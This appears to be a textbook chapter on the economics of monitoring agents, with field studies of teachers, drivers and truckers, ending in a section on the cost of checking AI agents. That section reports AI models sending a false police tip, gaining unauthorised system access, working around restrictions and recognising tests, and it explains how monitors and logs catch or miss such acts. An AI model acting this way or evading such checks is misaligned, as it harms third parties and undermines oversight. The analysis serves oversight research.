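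A machine can record attendance if no third party does. In rural India, the charity Seva Mandir ran one-teacher village schools, many of them too remote for regular inspection. In randomly selected schools, a pupil photographed the teacher with the class at the start and end of each day, using a camera with a tamper-proof date and time. The charity paid these teachers according to the number of days with valid photographs. *Monitoring Works* (Duflo and Hanna, 2005) reports that teachers were absent 42% of the time in the comparison schools and 22% in the schools with cameras. Researchers measured absence through unannounced visits to both groups, so the figures don't depend on the photographs.

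After a year, pupils in the schools with cameras scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests and were 40% more likely to get into regular schools. These gains are hard to value in money, so comparing costs and benefits is less direct here than in Olken's study.

The camera alone probably wouldn't have achieved this. Under the pay formula, a teacher who had already missed most of a month got the same minimum whether or not they came in for the last few days. Such teachers tended to stay away until the next month, although the camera was still recording. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011) fitted a model of teachers' daily decisions in *Incentives Work* and also concluded that teachers responded strongly to the money.

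*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008), by Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster, describes a later project in the same region, where an accurate record became useless. Government nurses had to stamp the time on a card with a machine, and the health administration promised to cut the pay of those who were absent too often. Attendance improved sharply at first. Then local health officials began excusing the nurses from more and more days, and within about a year and a half the scheme had no effect. The machine kept working, but F had fallen to almost nothing. Seva Mandir paid its own teachers and wanted them in class, whereas the officials in charge of the nurses apparently had little wish to punish them.

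### What happens to the conduct nobody checks

Committees in the Indonesian villages that expected an audit gave more of the project jobs to their relatives. An auditor who compares bills with materials won't notice this if the relatives do the work. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that officials replace one form of corruption with another.

*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports a field experiment that tested for the same thing in ordinary work. The researchers hired students to identify euro coins, checked some students' work and penalised mistakes. Checks improved the quality of the work only when the penalties were harsh, but they made students less punctual under both harsh and mild penalties. About 10% of the students stole coins, whether or not their work was checked.

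But agents who are monitored don't always shift their misconduct to where it is harder to detect. Brazilian municipalities didn't move their budgets into areas where theft was harder to detect. A second draw decided which projects the auditors would examine, so a mayor couldn't tell which spending was safe. Indian teachers who came to school more often were just as likely to be teaching when they got there. A teacher who had already walked to school and was facing a class had little to gain by not teaching. The risk seems greatest when agents know exactly what the principal will look at and can easily cut back on something else.

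### When monitoring becomes cheaper

So far the contract has stayed fixed while q changed, but over a longer period a fall in c can change the contract itself. Most minibus owners in Nairobi hire a driver, who pays them a fixed sum each day and keeps any fares above that. The driver has good reason to collect fares, but the owner pays for repairs, so drivers take rough shortcuts that damage the vehicle. Owners can't see the route or tell whether low fares are due to bad luck or low effort.

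In *Monitoring in Small Firms*, Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024) put tracking devices in about 250 of these minibuses. Half of the owners, chosen at random, could see the data on their phones immediately, while the rest waited six months. Every minibus had a device, so any difference between the groups came from the owners' access to the data.

Owners who could see the data asked for a smaller daily payment but expected more work and less damage. Kelley and colleagues found that drivers did work longer hours and took fewer of the risks that lead to repairs. The owners' costs fell and their profits rose, though these profits don't include the price of the device because the owners got the data for free. There was also some evidence that owners with the data expanded their businesses, so being unable to watch a second driver may be one reason small firms stay small.

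The drivers seem to have benefited too. Kelley wrote on a World Bank blog that 65% of drivers said the device made their job easier, and many of them attributed this to the owner's trust, even though owners were monitoring them more closely than before. Perhaps drivers no longer had to argue with the owner in the evening about what had happened that day, because the device had recorded it.

Cheaper monitoring reduced the harm that vehicle owners cared about, but unsafe driving didn't become less frequent, even though owners received information about it. This is probably because owners pay for a broken suspension but bear little of the cost of an injured passenger.

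American trucking went through a similar change on a much larger scale when firms began installing on-board computers in the late 1980s. The simpler ones, called trip recorders, stored the truck's speed and engine idling time. More advanced ones also sent the truck's location to the dispatcher. George Baker and Thomas Hubbard used national surveys of trucks to study how ownership changed as the computers spread.

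Before the computers, a firm could employ its drivers or hire drivers who owned their trucks, and both arrangements had drawbacks. An employed driver might speed to gain time for a longer break, which wastes fuel and wears out the engine at the firm's expense. A driver who owned the truck would look after it, but had to find the money to buy it and could bargain with the firm over each load. Selling the truck to the driver is like selling the job to the contractor in the insulation example.

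Trip recorders, a type of on-board computer, let trucking firms check how their employees drove. In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), Baker and Hubbard found that driver ownership of trucks fell most for the kinds of haul where on-board computers spread fastest, and particularly for long trips. Because checking had become cheaper, firms had less need to make drivers bear the whole financial risk of the truck.

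The two kinds of computer also affected whether manufacturers delivered goods with their own trucks or hired a trucking company, but in opposite directions. In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003), Baker and Hubbard found that trip recorders led to more deliveries by manufacturers' own fleets, while the computers that reported a truck's location led to more use of trucking companies. Their explanation is that a manufacturer's own drivers often have other duties, such as unloading and sorting goods for customers, and a manufacturer that can check the driving separately can more easily give one person both jobs. Knowing where every truck is helps most in finding a load for the return journey, which a trucking company with many customers is better placed to do.

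The larger gain apparently came from knowing where trucks were rather than from catching bad drivers. Hubbard estimated in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (2003) that by 1997 advanced on-board computers had raised capacity use by 13% in the trucks that had them, and by about 3% across the industry.

These trucking studies are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiments, because firms chose whether to install the computers. A firm that had already decided to replace independent drivers with employees would have had more reason to buy them. But this doesn't easily explain why trip recorders and location tracking were associated with opposite changes in who delivered the goods.

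## When checking makes behaviour worse

People sometimes do worse work once somebody starts checking it, and a principal can then lose by checking even if c is zero. The people being checked may take it as a sign of distrust, stop caring about the work for its own sake, or realise that a well-informed principal will forgive them. Checking doesn't always have a bad effect, and most of the minibus drivers in Nairobi said that the owners' tracking devices made their job easier.

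### Control as a sign of distrust

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the effect of distrust in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). An agent had 120 points and could transfer any number of them to a principal, who received two points for each one. The principal could first impose a minimum transfer at no charge, set at 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the group. Agents said in advance how much they would transfer with and without the minimum.

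An agent who cared only about money would transfer nothing if free to choose, so imposing the minimum would always increase the transfer. The table shows the actual transfers, rounded to the nearest point.

| Minimum transfer | Principals who imposed it | Average transfer with the minimum | Average transfer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 12 | 25 |
| 10 | 29% | 18 | 23 |
| 20 | 48% | 25 | 27 |

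Principals who imposed the lowest minimum got about half as much as those who left the agent free. Many agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. When the experimenters set a minimum of 10 themselves, agents transferred considerably more than when the principal chose to impose it.

A minimum works like a check that catches everyone who gives less than that amount. Anything above the minimum still depends on the agent's goodwill. Suppose four agents in ten would transfer nothing and the other six would transfer 40 points each. A minimum of 10 brings in 40 more points from the first four, but the principal loses overall if the other six each cut their transfers by more than about 7 points. The same minimum can therefore help the principal in one group and backfire in another, depending on how many agents were generous to begin with.

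The net loss has proved hard to reproduce. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer repeated the version with a minimum of 10 in *The Hidden Costs of Control: An Unsuccessful Replication Study* (2007). Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner then ran four repetitions of the versions with minimums of 5 and 10, with 476 subjects (*Hidden costs of control: four repetitions and an extension*, 2012). Many agents again gave less when controlled, but the reduction was usually too small to cancel what the principal gained from the minimum. FORRT's catalogue of replications records the outcome as mixed (*The Hidden Costs of Control*).

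In the 2012 study, the hidden costs of control did exceed the benefits among another 228 subjects, whose pay didn't depend on their choices. People lose no money by getting angry at a hypothetical boss, so surveys that ask workers how they would react to control probably exaggerate the damage.

### Replacing a person's own reasons

The economist Bruno Frey argued in 1993 that monitoring makes shirking riskier but can also weaken the reasons people already had for working well, such as loyalty or pride. Economists call this second effect *crowding out*. The idea comes from psychologists, who had found that rewards can make people less interested in a task if the rewards feel like an attempt to control them.

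Suppose a contractor gains £500 by skimping on the joints but takes enough pride in good work to give up £550 for it. Without checks, the contractor seals the joints. Now suppose that regular checks reduce the value of that pride to £100, and that the penalty F is £5,000. If the landlord checks 5% of houses, the expected penalty is £250. Added to the remaining pride, that comes to £350, which is less than the £500 gained by skimping, so the contractor skimps. The landlord has to check at least 8% of houses to get the same work as with no checks at all.

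Frey expected crowding out to be stronger in personal relationships, because a check by someone who knows the agent is more likely to come across as distrust. Consistent with this, managers in one survey worked fewer hours when their chief executive monitored them closely, but more when a parent company did. But the survey measured effort only by hours worked, and monitoring by how regular and formal the evaluations were.

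Dickinson and Villeval (2004), in *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?*, tested Frey's argument with 182 students in Lyon. Agents had one minute to climb a hidden curve on a screen by clicking a button. They could climb faster by paying for larger steps, and reaching the target height of 75 cost them 20 points on average. They earned 100 points unless a check found that they had missed the target, in which case they earned 60 if they had reached a height of 40 and 20 if they hadn't. Principals chose the probability of a check. Any probability up to 20% was free, 50% cost 15 points and 100% cost 84.

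A selfish agent who stopped at 40 would save 20 (g) but lose 40 (F) if checked, so reaching the target was worthwhile only if the probability of a check (q) was at least 50%. Yet about a quarter of the agents reached the target when there was no chance of a check.

Each subject played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners and ten with a single partner, after meeting them for a five-minute chat about siblings, music and holidays. In half the sessions the principal earned more when the agent climbed higher, and in the other half the principal got a flat fee. Each additional 10 percentage points of q raised the agent's height by about 1.1 points among strangers, and also among pairs who had met if the principal got a flat fee. When the pair had met and the principal profited from the work, more frequent checks had no effect on average.

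Personal pairs started from a higher level, so by the same estimates they did better than strangers when the probability of a check (q) was below about 40% and worse when it was above. Their average performance fell at high rates of checking and recovered only when a check was nearly certain. This roughly matches the example of the proud contractor, but the shortfall compared with strangers at high q was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

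The result could also arise because principals checked more after seeing poor work. In a lasting pair, a persistently weak agent would face more checks, so high q would go with low output even if the checks discouraged nobody. But this can't easily explain why pairs with a flat-fee principal showed no such effect, since those principals also responded to poor work. Dickinson and Villeval suggest that some pairs were punishing each other, with principals paying for extra checks after a bad round and agents giving up some of their own pay to reduce the principal's.

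The evidence for crowding out is weak, and two versions of the same study describe it differently. One version of *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* reports "no strong support for the crowding-out hypothesis", while the abstract of the version published in 2008 reports "some evidence" that effort falls above a threshold. In both versions, checks generally made people work harder. Principals evidently expected this, because they set q, the level of checking, to zero in only 53 of 1,820 rounds.

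### What people infer from a check

People may react badly to checks even if they don't mind being watched. If the principal knows something the agent doesn't, the decision to check can reveal it, and the agent may work less hard because of what they learned.

In Dirk Sliwka's model, from *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm* (2007), some people are fair, some are selfish, and conformists do what they think most others do. The principal knows better than a newcomer how common each type is.

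Suppose 40% of the contractors on every building site are conformists. On a good site, another 40% always do good work and 20% are selfish; on a bad site, those figures are 10% and 50%. Good work is worth £2,000 a house to the landlord. A check costs £50 and forces everyone to do at least the visible half of the job, worth £1,000. If landlords check only on bad sites, conformists who see no checks conclude that most people there do good work, and do the same. Conformists who see checks do only the visible half.

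| Average value to the landlord per house | No checks | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Good site** | £1,600 | £1,350 |
| **Bad site** | £1,000 | £1,050 |

Each landlord is therefore right to check only on the bad site. On the good site, even free checks would lower the value of the work, because the conformists would draw the wrong conclusion from them.

Similar reasoning can explain crowding out. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modelled an employer who knows more than the worker about the worker's talent or how unpleasant the job is (*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, 2003). Suppose a trainee tiler values a perfect floor at £100 and puts the effort of attempting one at £60. A trainee who expects to succeed 70% of the time will try. If the foreman then starts supervising closely, as foremen usually do with weak trainees, the trainee may lower that estimate to 50% and stop trying, because the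 attempt now has an expected value of only £50. The supervision has to add at least £10 of incentive to get the trainee trying again.

These inferences require a principal who knows something about the agent or the job, which may be why a check by a stranger does less harm. They don't explain why it mattered in Lyon whether the principal profited from the work. Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson's *Pride and Prejudice* (2008) might explain it. In their model, people want to be well thought of, especially by people they respect. An agent may respect a principal less for imposing controls, and so care less about the principal's good opinion. A check that also makes the principal richer is more likely to look greedy.

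All three theories fit Falk and Kosfeld's finding that agents gave more when the minimum was part of the rules than when the principal imposed it, since agents can't learn anything about the principal from a rule the principal didn't choose. But resentment would also explain the finding, because agents would have nobody to resent for the minimum. To separate resentment from the three theories, an experiment would have to vary what the principal knows while keeping the principal's choice of control the same.

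### When knowing more weakens a threat

Checks can also weaken incentives when the agent is entirely selfish and learns nothing from them. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) showed that cheaper information about an agent's performance can make it harder for the principal to commit to a threat.

Suppose a landlord needs to insulate two houses, one after the other, and values a dry house at £10,000. Half of all contractors are skilled. A skilled contractor has a 90% chance of producing a dry house if they seal the joints and a 50% chance if they skimp. An unskilled contractor has a 20% chance either way. Skimping saves a skilled contractor £500, and the job on the second house is worth £2,000 to them. No contractor has a reason to seal the joints on the second house, because there is no third job to win.

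If the first house is damp and the landlord can't find out why, the contractor is probably unskilled (an 89% chance, if skilled contractors seal the joints), so the landlord hires someone else for the second job. A skilled contractor therefore does better to seal the joints. Leaving them unsealed saves £500 but raises the chance of losing the second job from 10% to 50%, which costs £800 on average.

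Now suppose an engineer can examine the damp and tell the landlord whether the contractor is skilled. The landlord will want to keep a skilled contractor, who has a 50% chance of a dry second house, compared with 35% for a randomly chosen replacement. Skilled contractors know they will get the second job whatever happens to the first house, so they skimp.

The landlord gets £9,525 on average from the two houses without the engineer, but only £7,600 with the engineer, even if the examination is free. Once the house is damp, it makes sense for the landlord to forgive a skilled contractor's bad luck, but a contractor who expects this has less reason to seal the joints, so damp becomes more likely. It wouldn't help if the engineer also found the unsealed joints, because the landlord would still rather have a skilled contractor who skimped than a stranger.

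The cost of the examination decides whether the threat is believable:

- If c is above £577, the landlord never pays for an examination, and skilled contractors seal the joints.
- If c is below £167, the landlord always examines a damp house, and they skimp.
- Between the two, either outcome can be stable. A landlord who expects skimping thinks it more likely that a damp house came from a skilled contractor, and so has more reason to look.

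If the price falls from £600 to £100, the landlord ends up about £2,000 worse off.

This is consistent with Holmström's informativeness principle, under which extra information about effort improves the contract. Holmström assumes a principal who can commit to a pay formula, whereas the landlord here can't commit to ignoring what the engineer finds. Crémer therefore describes the problem as a promise not to renegotiate becoming less credible. Crémer (2010), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, found that restricting the flow of information can also give an agent a stronger incentive to reveal what they know, even when there is no hidden effort.

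A principal could keep the threat credible by staying at a distance, for example by buying from a separate company instead of running a department whose problems are easy to investigate. The drawback is that a landlord without an engineer sometimes drops a skilled contractor who was unlucky. In the example, that loss is much smaller than the gain from better work on the first house. If sealing the joints made little difference to the chance of damp, the landlord would do better to hire the engineer.

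### When to leave a cheap check unused

Goodwill matters most when agents already do more than a check could force them to. Audits worked on Indonesian roads, where committees were stealing about a quarter of the money and had little goodwill to lose. The landlord of the good building site has much more to lose, and should not use even a free check if newcomers would take it as a bad sign. Goodwill can also depend on the employer. Nagin and colleagues found that whether the fundraising callers took advantage when checks became rarer was related to how well they thought the company treated them.

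The principal can often avoid giving offence by making checks routine. If the landlord checks every new contractor's first three houses, and says so before anyone starts, nobody has reason to feel singled out. This is safer than starting to check one person halfway through a job. But routine checks don't help if people stop caring about the work whenever somebody checks it.

In that case, a few checks can be worse than none or many. Suppose half of the contractors have the pride described earlier and the rest have none. Half do good work without checks, none do at a checking rate of 5%, and all do at 10%. So if c falls enough for the landlord to afford a rate of 5% but not 10%, the landlord still has no reason to start checking.

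Whether Crémer's problem arises depends on what the principal will do with the findings. If the landlord can use the engineer's report only to decide whom to keep, and would forgive a skilled contractor, the landlord may do better not to read it. The owners in Nairobi could also use what they learned to renegotiate the driver's daily payment and ask for more careful driving. Likewise, a landlord who can write and enforce a contractual penalty for unsealed joints has good reason to pay the engineer.

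## What it costs to check the work of AI agents

A landlord can ask three things about a contractor: whether the house is dry, what the contractor did behind the render, and whether the contractor works as carefully in houses that nobody inspects. Someone who gives a task to an AI agent can ask much the same:

- Is the output right?
- What did the agent do to produce it?
- Would the agent act the same way if nobody were watching?

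A good result from checking an AI agent's output doesn't guarantee good results for its actions or its unobserved conduct. An agent might fix a bug correctly but open files it had no permission to read, and an agent that behaves well in every test might behave worse elsewhere. Checking the output takes someone who understands the task, while checking the actions means going through a record that can run to thousands of steps. Unobserved conduct is the hardest to check, because the checker has to infer it from observed conduct.

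### Is the output right?

Programmers usually check each other's work before it goes into a shared program. A programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, and a project maintainer merges it or sends it back. Many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) replace the maintainer with automated tests, which cost almost nothing to run. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) measured what these tests miss.

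METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 pull requests written by AI agents and 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged, without saying who had written what. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR scored the agents relative to that figure: a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests.

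Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR also estimated the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, it was about 50 minutes when automated tests judged the work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did.

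Today's agents would probably do better, since that model dates from September 2025. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise after the maintainer's comments. But the study is good evidence that a check that takes little effort can pass a lot of work that an expert would reject.

METR's study gives less information about how long the expert's check takes, because METR asked the maintainers to time each review but did not publish the times. In an earlier METR experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers took 19% longer on average when allowed to use AI, and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Those figures are too old to apply to current tools.

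Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tries to build the maintainers' judgement into an automatic grader. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain. Some criteria are blocking, so a solution that fails any one scores zero. In October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. A month later, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These scores are weighted averages over many criteria, so they don't mean that a maintainer would merge 49% of the work.

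The developers spent over 40 hours on each task, but the grader can be reused. If it checks 1,000 solutions, 40 hours comes to 2.4 minutes per solution. A company that gives its agent a different task every day can't reuse a grader this way, so it has to pay for an expert or accept a weaker check.

Some of the criteria concern omissions. A user might report a bug in one part of a program when the same bug also exists in a similar part. An agent that fixes only the reported bug has done what the user asked, and the new code may look fine, so a reviewer has to know the rest of the program to notice the problem. Human reviewers miss such things too. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution Cognition chose after its audits differed from the change the project had originally accepted.

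### Volume and plausible errors

Errors are also harder to spot when bad work looks as good as careful work. Readers used to be able to take clumsy writing as a warning that a paper might be poor. Singh (2025), in *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance*, argues that polished presentation is no longer the sign of scholarship it was, because AI can produce it without the scholarship. In the terms of Dye's model, the principal has lost a signal that was available before any investigation and showed which work to investigate.

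ArXiv, the repository where researchers post papers before peer review, has this problem on a large scale. Its monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Moderators check whether a paper belongs on the site, but they don't referee it. Spending five more minutes on each paper would take them another 3,400 hours a month, the work of about 21 full-time people.

Steinn Sigurðsson of arXiv told CERN Courier that the growing number of papers held back for review "puts a major strain on both the staff and the volunteer moderators". The Decoder reported that arXiv lacks the resources for in-depth quality checks and now relies more on outside peer review. Since October 2025, arXiv has generally posted review articles and position papers in computer science only if a journal or conference has already accepted them, which saves its moderators work but leaves the checking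 to outside reviewers.

In October 2026, arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, according to *Times Higher Education*. A cap turns away good papers as well as bad ones because it ignores quality.

Scientists face a similar queue earlier in their work. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, concluded that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. These figures are self-reported, and a longer backlog isn't necessarily bad, since it may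 contain better ideas. But making hypotheses easier to produce won't speed up science in proportion unless testing them becomes easier too.

### What did the agent do?

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one of the pages had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, but the page didn't contain a description.

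The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator, but the police called the delay "unacceptable".

The instructions made the mistake easier to overlook. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. A monitor that only compared the action with this list could have missed the mistake. To catch it, the monitor would have had to understand what the form was for.

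Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case alongside others in which Claude exploited a software flaw or worked around a restriction to reach data. The company said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Its figures come from its own search, so they exclude any cases the search missed.

In an earlier search of this kind, in July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) from cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August it discovered that the scan had left out some transcripts, which revealed a fourth incident, from January. The British insulation audits had the same limitation, since a checker can't inspect work it doesn't know about.

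The company then widened the search, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes:

1. A first scan covered roughly 481 million transcripts and looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.
3. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

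At one transcript a minute, a person working 1,800 hours a year would take about 85 years to read the flagged transcripts and more than 4,400 years to read them all. The reviewers went through 2.3 million flagged transcripts for every incident they confirmed. Random sampling works well for deterring a contractor, but it is a poor way to find events this rare. A 1% sample of the transcripts would probably have missed all four incidents.

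Long records cause the same difficulty within a single task. If one action in a record of a thousand is harmful, someone who reads a random tenth of the record has a 10% chance of seeing it. They also read it after the agent has acted. To prevent harm, a fast automatic monitor or a person has to check each action before it takes effect. If the agent takes 5 seconds per action and then waits another 30 for a person to approve it, the task takes seven times as long.

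If an agent divides a task among ten others, and each of those divides its part among ten more, there are 111 records for one result, one for each agent. A checker also has to read the messages between agents, because an agent can lose a restriction in the user's request when rephrasing the request for the next agent. When the result is wrong, it may be unclear which agent caused the problem, much as nobody can tell from a loaded truck which worker lifted less.

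Organisations may also have to pause work until they can monitor it reliably. Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after agents in one of them acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that several teams worked on tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring before AISI resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October.

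### Would it act the same way unobserved?

An inspector can learn a lot from a few random visits if the contractor doesn't know which houses the inspector will choose. When AI developers test models before release, they similarly rely in part on the model not knowing which cases are tests. If a model misbehaves in 1% of cases, 300 tests have a 95% chance of catching the misbehavior at least once.

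If the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those, the same 300 tests have only a 26% chance of catching it. The tester needs 3,000 tests, ten times as many, to get back to 95%, and no number is enough if the model recognises every test.

Recent models often suspect that someone is testing them. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in nearly all of the institute's alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This doesn't show that the model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test.

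Anthropic tried to measure whether suspecting a test affects what its models do. It used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each test transcript. The judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these percentages don't measure how much the choices changed or in which direction. Testers need to know a model's *evaluation invariance*, cheema's term for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it's in a test.

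A test can make a model look safer than it is, but it can also make the model look more dangerous, because a model that believes nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. In the four cybersecurity incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet.

No person can tell why a model acts as it does by reading the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on. However, many agents write out their plans in ordinary language before acting, and a monitor can read this text for warning signs. How useful this is depends on how closely the text matches what drives the agent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked several properties that make it possible to catch an AI agent's misconduct and found that many are weakening, some faster than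 they had expected.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking has become far easier for work that an agent can state and prove in a formal language. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that takes a precise statement and a proof broken into small steps, and confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check doesn't rely on trust in the author, so it works equally well for a careful mathematician and an AI agent inclined to cut corners.

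In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. About 45% came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Mathematicians have to check the other 400 or so by reading them. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A proof checker would catch a wrong sign that a human reader could easily miss.

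Software can have proofs too. It took people about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

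Someone still has to check that the proven statement is the one the client wanted. Suppose a client orders a program that sorts a list of names, and the agent proves that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement. The client also needs a proof that the output contains exactly the names that went in.

The real proofs need the same care. For one library, used with RISC-V computer chips, Claude proved that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is a much stronger result than running the programs on a million inputs without a crash. But the proof covers only programs that do one thing at a time, and it rules out only memory errors, not wrong answers.

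Even so, this saves the expert a lot of reading, because a statement of a few lines can have a proof of many thousands. The expert reads the statement and the definitions it depends on, and the computer checks the proof. In the landlord example, c no longer grows with the length of the job, but it does grow with the difficulty of describing what the landlord wants.

A great deal of work can't be checked by proof because its requirements are hard to state as theorems. A maintainer who rejects code because it's hard to read, for example, couldn't easily express readability as a theorem. A proof also covers only the output, so the checker would accept a correct proof even if the agent had broken into someone's computer to find it.

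### Logs and AI reviewers

Activity logs make an agent's actions easier to check, because the computer can record every step as it happens. They resemble the payroll records that kept Danish taxpayers honest about their wages. Logs also let a checker re-examine old conduct with a better question, as Anthropic did when it found the January incident in August. Records kept by others help too. The Philadelphia police could confirm the false tip from their own website, without relying on Anthropic's account.

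A log is useful only if a person or a program reads it. According to AISI, it is now typical to use one AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the text in which it plans them. This made it possible for Anthropic to review 9.2 million transcripts. A monitor can also be fast enough to prevent harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts cases into types) that checks for attempts to break out of a test environment. If it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

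AI reviewers also find faults that people have missed. While Cognition was building its benchmark, an agent in one of its automated audits found a security flaw in code that an open-source project had already accepted. A person confirmed the flaw before Cognition reported it to the maintainers. This division of labour is sensible because confirming a specific fault usually takes much less time than searching for one.

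A second reviewer helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20% of faults. If the second also misses 20% and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, the two together miss 4%. If the second misses 60% of the faults the first missed, together they miss 12%.

AI models seem to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These were exam-style questions, so the figure doesn't apply directly to code review or monitoring. Still, a client who has three similar models check an agent's work shouldn't count their agreement as three independent opinions.

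A user can measure how often a reviewer misses faults by slipping known ones into the work and counting how many the reviewer finds, much as Rahman's restaurant owner tests the person who counts the till. Creating realistic faults takes work, and the test only shows how well the reviewer finds faults that people thought of. Combining different kinds of checks may help more, since a test suite, a log and a person who knows the client's business are unlikely to all miss the same fault.

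### Reading a model's internal activity

Translating a model's internal activity into text could eventually reduce the effort needed to judge how it behaves when unobserved. Interpretability researchers study how neural networks produce their behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to get, but that tools for translating parts of its activity into words are improving. Anthropic is already building monitors based on these tools.

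Such a tool has the advantage of not depending on what the model writes. If a model's internal activity represents the situation as a test, a monitor may detect this even when the model doesn't mention it. The scores for Mythos 5.2 came from a method of this kind. But the translation of that activity can be wrong, and a person who can't read the activity directly has trouble checking it. Lindsey's team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard, so for now the tools help people decide which cases need a closer look.

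### Outside assessors

Most of the evidence on how AI agents behave belongs to the companies that build them. An outside assessor therefore has to work to get access to the evidence as well as to examine it, and the result depends on the terms of access. The table compares three recent arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the assessor could see | What the company could change |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release | The model, through its public-style interface, and some information from Anthropic | Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text |
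| METR staff inside Anthropic | Six people have access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors inside OpenAI | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The terms in the first row come from METR's summary of the Mythos 5.2 evaluation (2026). Anthropic described the second arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI described the third in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI's four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

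METR did the Mythos evaluation without payment, so it avoided the conflict of interest that affected Gujarat's auditors, who were paid by the plants they audited. But the evaluation drew partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher, so METR was checking a report with some help from the people who had made it. For a broader understanding, METR referred readers to a separate assessment for which it had much more internal information.

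An assessor inside the company can ask follow-up questions. The company also saves some effort because it doesn't have to prepare a new package of evidence for every question. But it has to protect its secrets, and an assessor who wants to be invited back may hesitate to write a harsh report, even if they are unpaid.

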